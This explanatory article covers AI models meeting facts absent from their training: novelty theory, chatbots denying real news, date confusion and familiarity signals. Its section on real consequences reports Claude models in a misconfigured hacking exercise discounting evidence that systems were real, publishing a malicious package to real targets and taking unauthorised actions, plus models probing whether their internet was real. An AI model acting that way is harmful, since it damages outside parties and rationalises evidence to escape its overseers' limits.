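# When a situation is new to an AI model but common in the world

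## What does it mean for a situation to be new to a model but not to the world?

An AI model learns from a fixed body of data that never covered the whole world and goes out of date. So every model eventually encounters something absent from its training, such as last month's election or a town's local custom. Computer scientists mostly study this as novelty detection, in which a system has to detect that an input is unlike what it has learned. Anyone deciding what the model should do next also needs to know whether somebody else has encountered the situation before.

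Kangaroos were new to Volvo's system for avoiding large animals, but they are familiar to Australian drivers. Volvo had developed the system in Sweden with moose as the test animal, and a moose stays more or less level as it moves. When Volvo tested the system in Australia, The Drive reported, the kangaroos' hopping threw off the car's depth perception, which registered an animal rushing closer and then backing off. Kangaroos figure in 20,000 car accidents a year in Australia, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

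Whether the kangaroo was new depends on which of two records we compare it with. The *training record* is everything that went into the model's training. The *world's record* is everything anyone has documented or knows, whether or not it went into the training. A *precedent* is an earlier case similar enough, in the ways that matter to the decision, to guide what to do now. A situation is *new to the model* if the world's record holds a precedent for it but the training record doesn't. It is *unprecedented* if neither record holds one.

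### The four cases

Two records give four combinations.

| Precedent in the training record? | Precedent in the world's record? | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Familiar | A moose in front of the Volvo |
| No | Yes | New to the model | A kangaroo in front of the same car; the euro in Bulgaria, for a model whose data ends in 2024 |
| No | No | Unprecedented | The first human infection with H5N5 bird flu, on the day doctors found it |
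| Yes | No | Outdated or fictional | The lev as money in a Bulgarian shop today; a dragon on the road |

The Bulgarian example depends on a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, at 1.95583 lev to the euro, according to the European Central Bank's *Bulgaria introduces the euro* (2026). Both currencies circulated for a month, and on 1 February the euro became the only legal tender, according to Banka Slovenije's *Bulgaria joined the euro area on 1 January 2026* (2026). A model with a 2024 cutoff therefore lacks the fact that Bulgaria uses the euro and retains the outdated fact that it uses the lev. The outdated fact is probably harder to catch, because the lev is familiar from many mentions in the training data.

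The bottom row of the table is for situations that a model treats as real and current because of its training, but that no longer exist or never did. If the row were strictly for situations missing from the world's record, it would be empty, because that record includes history books and novels and so contains everything the model learned about the lev and about dragons. In that record, however, the lev is history and dragons are fiction. Models also make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a real news event from after their cutoff as invented.

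A situation is unprecedented only the first time it happens. Washington State reported the world's first human case of H5N5 in November 2025, according to *Fatal Human Case of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N5)*, so a doctor who sees a second patient has a precedent.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *Retrieval* means fetching outside text, by a web search or from a database, and giving it to the model. *Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. If a traveller asks which currency to take to Sofia, retrieval finds the answer in seconds, so the model has no need to abstain. The doctors with the first H5N5 patient could not have found an earlier case by searching.

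A failure alone does not show whether a situation was new to the model. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily tests of a Tesla on Queensland roads that produced more than 500 safety-critical events. The testers had to step in more than 90% of the time with time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones, and the car once kept to a school-zone limit in the evening. Zheng classes most of the incidents as everyday situations, and they are certainly common in the world. But Zheng does not report what Tesla trained the software on, so we can't tell whether they were new to it. A system can train on thousands of school zones and still misread the next one, in which case the problem is skill and novelty detection will not help.

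### A formal account, and the record it leaves out

Researchers have defined novelty in several competing ways, and *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) collects some of them. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, defined it as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Pat Langley defined it as a transformation of the environment. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) aims to cover the whole range with one set of definitions. It is the most useful starting point because it makes the comparison with a record explicit.

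Their agent (a robot, a classifier, a game player) lives in a world that it can reach only through sensors and the processing attached to them. Let E be the collection of all world states the agent has experienced so far. Let D(s, e) measure how much two states differ for the purposes of the agent's task, so that two states which the task treats alike have a difference of zero, however unlike they look. And let δ be a threshold, the largest difference the task can tolerate. A state s is then a *world novelty* if

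min D(s, e) over all e in E > δ

A state s is new if even the most similar state the model has experienced is too different from it. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, score novelty similarly, by the distance to the nearest class the agent already knows. Their running example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. They stress that novelty is specific to an agent. A guest the robot has never seen may be someone the night porter has known for years.

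Boult and colleagues add two further tests. *Observation novelty* applies the same formula to sensor input. *Agent novelty* occurs when the agent cannot match the input to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for unknown things. The tests can give different results. In *faux novelty*, the world state is not new, but the observation or the agent's response marks it as new, as when a transmission glitch distorts the picture of a familiar scene. In *ignored novelty*, the state or the observation is new, but the agent fails to register it. The kangaroo looks like ignored novelty if the car's software took it for an ordinary animal moving oddly, since a wrong match does not count as agent novelty.

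Both errors carry over to language models. Boult and colleagues note that E holds what the agent has experienced, which may be far more than it remembers. Faux novelty can therefore arise when a village by-law appears once in the training data but leaves no usable trace, so the model later treats it as unknown. An example of ignored novelty is a user asking about a drug approved after the cutoff and the model answering fluently about an older drug with a similar name. Ignored novelty is more dangerous because a model that detects nothing unusual has no reason to search or abstain.

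The framework has no term for the world's own history, a gap that the name "world novelty" obscures. E belongs to one agent, so by the formula a kangaroo is a world novelty for a car that has encountered only moose, just as the first H5N5 patient was for every doctor alive. The definitions therefore don't distinguish situations that are new to one agent from those that are new to everyone.

A second record repairs this. Write T for the training record and W for the world's record, and keep D and δ the same for both, since otherwise the two results cannot be compared. A situation s is new to the model if

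min D(s, e) over T > δ, while min D(s, e) over W ≤ δ

and unprecedented if both minimums exceed δ. Outdated facts and fiction aside, W contains T. So a situation with no precedent in W has none in T either, while a situation with no precedent in T may still have one in W.

The philosopher Margaret Boden made the same distinction for human ideas in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, in addition, nobody has had it before. Children regularly come up with ideas that are new to them but have been in textbooks for years. Boden notes that H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity, which matches the containment of T in W. She also qualifies her definition of H-creativity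 with "so far as we know", which is apt because a child can tell that an idea is new to her but needs a textbook or a teacher to learn that it is old.

A model is in the same position as the child. Boult and colleagues point out that, in general, only an oracle with access to the full record and the true measure of difference can establish that something is novel, even relative to a single agent's experience. A model can at best estimate a situation's distance from T, perhaps by using a *familiarity signal*, a pattern in its internal activity that shows whether it has seen much about a thing in training. The situation's distance from W depends on documents and people the model has never had access to, but the model can still make an informed guess. For example, a model that has never come across a certain small town can be fairly sure that the town has a mayor whose name many people know,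 which is a reason to look the name up. If this reasoning is right, a model can often detect that something is unfamiliar, but the model needs outside evidence to find out whether that thing is also new to the world.

### Precedent depends on how one describes the case

The discussion so far has relied on D and δ without examining them. Any situation is unique if described in enough detail and common if described coarsely enough, so we can't say whether it has happened before until we fix the level of description.

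For example, a power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened nearly a third of San Francisco and left driverless Waymo taxis stalled in the streets.

The coarsest useful description of the situation is that a traffic light has stopped working. Existing sources cover this thoroughly. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to stop as if there were stop signs in all directions and then proceed with caution. Axios observed in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that broken lights should be a routine problem for self-driving cars, and at a single junction they were. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its software already handled dark signals as four-way stops and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the outage.

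A more specific case is a large fleet of driverless cars meeting dark traffic signals all over a city at once. Waymo's cars sometimes asked for confirmation before crossing, a precaution from the early days of the service that had worked in smaller outages. This time a spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion until Waymo paused the service. Human drivers had a precedent even for a widespread outage. Caltrans had told them the rule in *When the Power is Off, Treat Signals as Stop Signs* (2019) and reminded them of it on message signs across the state. But Waymo called an event of this size a unique challenge for autonomous technology.

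At the finest level of detail, a situation such as a delivery van halfway over the line at a particular corner, at a particular minute, has never happened before.

The right level of description includes the details that would change the decision if they were different. For a car at the junction, the colour of the van doesn't matter, but the presence of a police officer directing traffic does, because emergency personnel overrule the signals, as Caltrans reminds drivers. The number of dark lights elsewhere in the city hardly matters to a driver who knows the stop-sign rule. It mattered a great deal to Waymo because it determined how quickly a car's request would get an answer. The same evening was therefore familiar for the driver's decision but close to unprecedented for Waymo's.

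*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "contextual novelty" for a known thing appearing in a setting where it is very unlikely, such as a deer in a crowded city street. The blackout was somewhat similar, because each dark signal was familiar and only the number of them was unusual.

A small experiment by Boult and colleagues shows that a physical change to a situation may make little difference to what an agent should do. They used CartPole, a simulated cart that must move left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the strength of gravity, or the force of each push, while their agent went on calculating with the old values. Within reasonable limits, this did not hurt its performance. A constant sideways force on the cart did, because it changed which way the agent ought to push. They measure the effect by regret, the gap between the agent's performance and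 that of the best possible agent. Regret can only be calculated afterwards, though, and they warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, since something new may affect it in unpredictable ways. Choosing a level of description is therefore a judgement that can be wrong. Waymo's experience of small outages, for example, had given it no reason to think that scale mattered.

The bird flu case also looks less new when it is classed as an H5 infection rather than an H5N5 infection. Before the H5N5 patient, the United States had recorded 70 human infections with H5 viruses since 2024, according to *Fatal Human Case of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N5)*. H5N5 differs from the more common H5N1 in a protein that helps the virus leave an infected cell and spread to neighbouring cells, as Burke reported for Deutsche Welle. A doctor could reasonably rely on the earlier cases when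 deciding whether to isolate the patient, but would have to be more careful when choosing a drug that acts on that protein. The earlier cases were a poor guide to how ill the patient would become, since most of them were mild and this patient died.

Patent law has working rules for both problems, the outside record and the level of description. Under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, in the European Patent Office's *Part II*, an invention is new if it is not part of the state of the art, meaning everything made available to the public in any way before the filing date. What the inventor knew is irrelevant. The office's *Chapter IV*, part of its guidance for examiners, adds that place, language and age make no difference. It also says that examiners will mainly have the documents in the search report to work from. The legal standard covers the whole public record, but in practice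 examiners rely on a search, which can miss things. A model with a search tool has the same limitation.

The EPO's *Chapter VI* treats specific and general disclosures differently. An earlier disclosure of copper takes away the novelty of "metal", but a disclosure of "metal" does not usually take away the novelty of copper, and a disclosure of copper leaves every other metal new. The comparison with a model is imperfect in two ways. The wording of the applicant's claim fixes the level of description in advance, whereas a model has to work out the level from the decision it faces. And a general rule can be a good guide to action even if it would leave a specific invention new. The DMV's sentence about broken lights mentions no particular junction, but it tells a driver what to do at all of them.

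## What do models do when they meet established facts they were not trained on?

A chatbot can get a well-documented event wrong if the event was not in its training data. It may deny the event, invent an answer, or treat the evidence as fiction or as part of a test. This can happen even when the chatbot has a search tool, because it may skip the search or distrust the results.

### Denying the fact

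On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Within hours the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. OpenAI's ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, an AI search service, rejected the question's premise, saying Maduro was still in office "as of late 2025" and attributing any contrary claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini did not make the mistake.

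ChatGPT also suggested reasons the user might be confused, such as sensational headlines and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Marcus calls this fabrication, since news organisations had already reported the raid. The model's only evidence was that its training data contained no such event, as would be expected whether or not the raid had happened. Answering from memory, it could accurately have said that its information stopped at a certain date.

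WIRED described the wrong answers as expected, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the error to the decision about when to search. Live searches use computing power and slow the reply, so chatbot companies use automated routing to decide which questions get one, and they don't disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which, according to the Tow Center, meant less computation and possibly stale data. The Tow Center considers this a product defect in a service whose makers advertise real-time search.

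The retest is weaker evidence than it looks, because a patch would explain the correct answer on 5 January just as well. OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem when Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the first reports. But the Tow Center's conclusion doesn't depend on the retest. No model had trained on an event that was hours old, so Claude and Gemini must have used outside text to answer correctly. The training cutoff explains why ChatGPT had nothing about the raid in memory, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT relied on memory instead of outside text.

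Perplexity's answer also wrongly uses a statement about late 2025 to refute a claim about what happened in January. The statement may have been true and still have no bearing on later events. A model can therefore make this mistake even when it is given fairly recent text.

Most chatbots seem to have caught up quickly. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about the capture, and by 5 January most of them answered accurately. Some users may still have received wrong answers, though. In *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a blogger describes ChatGPT still denying in April that Maduro had fallen, after the blogger had finally persuaded it of Sanae Takaichi's rise to power in Japan. That is one person's experience, but it fits the Tow Center's description of a product that searches only some of the time.

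### Inventing an answer

A model can also make up material about real events missing from its training data, as it is known to do about things that don't exist. The invention is harder to spot when the subject is real. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reports converting a website to another format when Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war. Every link led to a missing page, and the model then explained why it placed 2026 in the future. The same request on Gemini's consumer site produced several current, high-quality links.

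This is a single forum complaint, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. The contrast between the two products is still informative, because the references existed and one version of Gemini could find them. The user guessed that Google had tuned the coding agent differently, but a missing or unused search tool would also explain the difference.

### Treating the evidence as fiction

The Antigravity user had run into *date confusion*, a model's doubt that the stated current date is real. The best-known case involves Google's Gemini 3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. When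 Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery. It kept rejecting his evidence until a Google search confirmed the year, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, and then apologised.

Some of this suspicion was defensible. Without a clock or an internet connection, a model has only the user's word for the date, and users do make things up. Gemini 2.5 had behaved similarly earlier that year. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes showing the model a security camera picture, and the model replied that the year on it was wrong. The user played along, and the model eventually maintained that it was in April 2024 and was receiving messages from 2025. Another participant pointed out that Google's consumer site gave the model tools for finding the date, but AI Studio, its developer site,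 did not.

Gemini 3 Pro sometimes questioned current facts even after a search, as shown by parts of its reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer, that a user published in February 2026. At least one prompt stated the date. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini found news from 2026 that mentioned JD Vance as vice-president, and its reasoning treated this as a sign of satire or an alternate reality. Asked about the leading AI models, it classed GPT-5.2, which was on sale at the time, as speculation. Asked about the year's most surprising events, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or someone was running a test. In another case, it cited the stated date as evidence of a test.

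The same user reported that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the visible harm was mostly extra time and computation. In January, ChatGPT had failed to fetch the evidence, which a better rule for when to search would have fixed. Gemini did fetch the evidence but discounted it. More searching may not help with that, because a model that treats its surroundings as staged can dismiss every new article as part of the staging.

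### Why a model might mistake the present for fiction

One likely reason is that any training document that describes a year after the cutoff has to be a forecast, a plan or fiction. To a model with a 2024 cutoff, a news report from 2026 may therefore resemble a novel more than it resembles the news. Nobody has shown that this caused Gemini's reasoning, but there is evidence that models learn a sense of "now" from the way people write about different years.

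van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it through verb tense. They gave models the opening "In [year] there" and compared the probability that the next word would be past tense (was, were) with the probability that it would be present or future (is, are, will). The model's *associative current year* is the first year y for which

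p(past | y) < p(present or future | y)

For 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, this year differed from the actual cutoff by 0.85 years on average. For one family of models, the researchers also counted how often each tense followed the same words in the training text. The counts closely matched the models' probabilities, which suggests that the models learned the pattern from that text.

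The researchers then put a date in the prompt. This changed the year that a model stated when asked directly in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. So a model can say that it is 2026 and still write about 2026 in the future tense. This could be why Gemini still treated 2026 as hypothetical in its reasoning after being told the date, though this is conjecture. The 13 models were small by current standards, and choosing the wrong tense is very different from dismissing a news report.

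A second possible reason is that developers train and test models on many artificial situations. If most of the strange inputs a model has seen were contrived, "this is a test" is a sensible first guess about a new one, and the model may make the same guess about real news, which is often strange. Google DeepMind found that in three sets of ethical tests, Gemini's reasoning often described the situation as a puzzle or a role-play. Those situations really were artificial, so the finding doesn't show how often the model misclassifies real ones. Training against prompt injection, in which someone puts hostile text on a web page to take control of a model, might also make a model too suspicious of what it retrieves, though this too is a guess.

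Training cutoffs and heavy testing don't explain why some models are worse than others, since every model has a cutoff and most developers test heavily. In experiments, Google DeepMind traced Gemini's date confusion largely to the example responses used in fine-tuning. A reader who ran a quick comparison also found some disbelief about dates in Google's open Gemma models and in Alibaba's Qwen.

### When the consequences are real

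Mistaking a real search result for fiction does little harm if the model still answers correctly, but this kind of mistake matters much more when the model can act. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Unlike Gemini, the Claude models therefore started from a false premise that people had given them.

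One of them, Claude Mythos 5, noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed that possibility. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the system date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. But a model in use should expect the date to be later than its training data. Fifteen outside systems installed the package.

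Anthropic first thought the models had acted on a mistaken but arguably reasonable belief, but it withdrew that explanation after running several experiments on the transcripts. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. Anthropic reports that the copies judged 79% of the evidence to be real, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly done so for about 1%. Part of the gap arises because the copies were asked directly, whereas the original reasoning ignored the question 27% of the time. But the original reasoning attributed the remaining 72% to the simulation, so the model was discounting evidence that it could recognise as real in isolation.

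The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they added stronger evidence that the situation was real, shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task. If so, the simulation story was at least partly a rationalisation, and a more accurate sense of the date would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

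In a separate incident, an unreleased research model did test, over a long stretch of reasoning, whether the internet it could reach was real. It decided it was on a full replica. It stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company, but that may have been luck, because it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

A model's belief about the purpose of a simulation may also matter. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini behaved less ethically when its reasoning described the situation as a puzzle or a role-play, and more ethically when it suspected a trap or a safety test. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, but it suggests that a model could behave worse if it mistakes a real situation for a game than if it mistakes it for a test.

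Anthropic responded by hardening its test environments, monitoring them more closely and setting stricter requirements for the outside firms that run them. Isolation alone won't cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also added tests for the behaviour itself. In a recreation of the package incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the recreation.

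There is less recent evidence about ordinary questions on the news. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in late August that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some of these errors came after its staff had published articles on the claims, so a published correction did not reliably lead to a correct answer. But accepting a false story is a different error from rejecting a true one, so it remains unclear whether the newest models still deny real events or doubt the date.

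## Can a model tell from its own internal signals that an unfamiliar thing is real?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a footballer who never appeared in its training data. The footballer may play in a regional league, or the user may have made up the name. The model's internal signals could in principle indicate both that the name is unfamiliar from training and that the person exists. Experiments have found a strong signal that a name is unfamiliar. The evidence for a signal that a person exists is weaker, and part of it probably comes from invented names looking different from real ones.

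### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced the familiarity signal inside Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones.

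Some features were active almost only on one group, and the best of them worked for all four kinds of entity. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These features also affect the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined nearly every question about unknown entities, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These effects arise partly in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some of them normally retrieve facts associated with a name. The "unknown" feature weakens their attention to the name, so they retrieve less information about it.

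*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities switch that default off. The researchers suspect that many invented answers arise when these features switch it off by mistake.

Ferrando and colleagues tested models on 283 songs released after their knowledge cutoff, which comes close to the case of something new to the model but not to the world. Across three models, the "unknown" feature was active on 53% to 76% of the titles and the "known" feature on 6% to 22%. The "unknown" feature therefore usually marked these real songs as unfamiliar, as it should. But it also responds to "Turquoise Submarine", a Beatles song that the researchers made up, so its activity alone can't show which unfamiliar titles are real.

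### Famous, obscure and invented names

An experiment that compares the two questions directly needs both obscure real names and invented ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used both to test four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka chose 42 famous entities (such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski), 42 obscure but real ones (such as lower-league athletes and small villages), and 42 fabricated ones (with names like "Roman Lewandowicz"). Each model got a question in Polish such as "Who is Roman Lewandowicz? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka recorded the model's activity at the last piece of the question, before it began to answer.

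The hunch behind the study was that recalling something familiar activates a small group of neurons strongly, while an unfamiliar name spreads the activity more widely. Let aᵢ be the activity of neuron i in one layer of the model. Its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and two measures show how widely the activity is dispersed. They are the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy (S):

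IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a single neuron has all the activity, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 and the entropy is 0. If N neurons share it equally, the IPR falls to 1/N and the entropy rises to log N. A few neurons have huge values whatever the input, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% of values before computing either measure. Neither measure requires training, although Brzezinka used the labels to pick the layer where each worked best.

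The third method, a *linear probe*, does require training. It takes the list of numbers h that represents the model's state at one layer and calculates

P(fabricated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both of them fitted to labelled examples. Brzezinka tested each probe on names left out of the fitting. A probe shows how much information a simple rule can extract from the model's activity, whether or not the model itself uses that information.

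The scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 means the scores separate the groups perfectly. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Athletes | Better dispersion measure | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous or fabricated? | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous or obscure? | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
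| Obscure or fabricated? | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

The first two rows show that the models register familiarity almost perfectly. The second row is more convincing because all its names are real, so the oddness of invented names can't explain the result. The signal also carries over between kinds of entity, since probes trained on one kind and tested on another averaged between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model.

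The third row compares obscure real athletes with fabricated ones, and its scores are weaker evidence than they look. Brzezinka tried dozens of layers and kept the best, which can produce respectable scores by luck alone. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and fabricated athletes thousands of times and repeated the selection. One shuffle in twenty scored above roughly 0.70 to 0.72 for dispersion, and above 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe. The groups in the third row are the same size, so similar limits should apply. By that standard, the smallest model's dispersion score of 0.70 is no better than luck. The probe's scores are clearly better than luck, so something in the models' activity differs between obscure and fabricated athletes.

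The probe may be detecting something other than whether the named person exists. The length of the names explains little of the result, but Brzezinka suggests that the invented names may be less plausible as Polish, or that the models may be partly familiar with the forms of the real ones. A lower-league athlete may also have appeared in a few training documents, in which case the probe is detecting a faint memory. Brzezinka concludes that the signal can help decide when a model should look something up, but can't be used to distinguish obscure things from nonexistent ones.

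The Bielik models' answers almost never reflected the signal. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete from each model, 2,520 in all, and found two refusals and one hedged reply. The rest were direct assertions, including biographies of people who don't exist. The instruction to answer in one sentence probably discouraged refusals, but it didn't rule them out. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the fabricated ones and 7 of the famous ones. Because it refused slightly more often for obscure real athletes than for fabricated ones, its refusals reflected how familiar an athlete was rather than whether the athlete existed.

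Familiarity is also a poor guide to whether the answer will be right. The smallest and largest Bielik models both recognised famous names almost perfectly, but under a strict judge, the smallest gave a fully correct answer for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19. Some errors were invented honours, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

### How much the spelling gives away

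A larger follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), provides better evidence that models can tell whether an entity exists. It used 1,200 real Polish entities, in ten bands of popularity measured by Wikipedia page views, and 240 fabricated ones. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe separated real from fabricated entities at AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the letter sequences in the names reached 0.79, so spelling accounts for much of the separation but not all of it.

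This result is hard to interpret as evidence that the models' internal signals show whether something exists. Every real entity had an article in the Polish Wikipedia, and many were well known, so the models had probably trained on text about a large share of them. The probe could therefore do well by separating things that appeared in the training data from things that didn't.

The other reason for doubt is how the scores varied with popularity. In the two families trained heavily on Polish, they rose with page views, with average correlations per model of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the correlation was never above 0.11, yet the probe still separated real names from fabricated ones. A score that reflects exposure should be higher for celebrities than for village musicians, so the probe in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 may be responding to how Brzezinka constructed the fabricated names.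 The study matched the names for length but didn't control for how common their parts are. Brzezinka acknowledges this gap and proposes testing real entities that appeared after the models' cutoffs.

The follow-up also strengthens the evidence that the familiarity signal can cause refusals. Brzezinka pushed Gemma 4's internal activity along a single "familiarity" direction while it answered. Pushing towards unfamiliar raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. When Brzezinka pushed the other way, refusals about obscure and fabricated athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model invented fluent biographies instead. Without any intervention, Gemma 4 refused more than half the time on real people but only 3% of the time on cities, so how often it refuses also depends on the type of question. The largest models of the other three families never refused in 1,600 answers each.

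### What models do with the signal

The gap between signal and behaviour also appears in models trained only to predict text. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often a name occurred in it. In a sample, the typical real name occurred about 100 to 2,000 times, depending on the type of fact, while the typical synthetic name occurred at most twice. Probes distinguished the two groups with AUROCs above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters.

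The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as they can without asserting what they don't know. Someone who has no idea where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still say "in his hometown". The Pythia models seldom gave such general answers. They named specific places even for made-up people, and the larger models assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific answer than to a correct general one. The researchers suggest that this is because the models learned to predict web text, which is usually specific.

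The largest test of how assistants behave is Jung and Gonen's *PHANTOMBENCH* (2026), a set of 62,411 concepts that appear not to exist. A program assembled them from pieces of real ones. For instance, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and combined fragments of conference names into "Methods in Intelligent Human". Jung and Gonen searched for each candidate in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and discarded any that appeared there. They tested 21 models, six of them on the full set, and counted a response as an invention unless the model abstained, which included saying that the concept doesn't exist.

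The models made things up far more often when the question took the concept's existence for granted. The six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was much wider for some models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, set to low reasoning effort, made something up in 4% of cases when asked whether a term existed, but in 73% when asked where it came from or took place. In a sample of 64 abstentions, about one in six still included false information about something related.

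The low rates on the direct question don't by themselves show that models can detect that something doesn't exist, because a model that answered "no" about every unfamiliar term would also do well, while denying many real things. Jung and Gonen compared the invented concepts with real ones, both rare (at most 15 appearances in the text collection) and common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare real concepts, but only at 0.322 with the rate on common ones. If some models were simply more cautious about everything, the second correlation should have been high too. So the models seem to treat invented and rare concepts alike. These are correlations between average rates, though, so a model could still distinguish individual invented concepts from rare real ones slightly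 better than chance.

Models can react differently to familiar and unfamiliar things even when neither is real. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 open models lists of untrue statements as context and then asked them about true ones. Some of the untrue statements came from fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home city, while others used newly made-up names. Compared with the fictional ones, the statements with made-up names generally led the models to abandon more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often over half.

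### Whether a question has an answer

A model may still be able to detect that someone knows the answer to a question, even if the model itself doesn't. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) looks for this ability. It distinguishes two reasons why a model may be unsure of the next word. The first is *epistemic* uncertainty, which means the model lacks knowledge, as when it hesitates after "Vänern is the largest lake in", where there is a right answer. The second is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which arises after a phrase like "Vänern is" because many continuations are natural and no amount of learning would settle on one.

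Nobody has a list of which words in ordinary text are knowable, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t)

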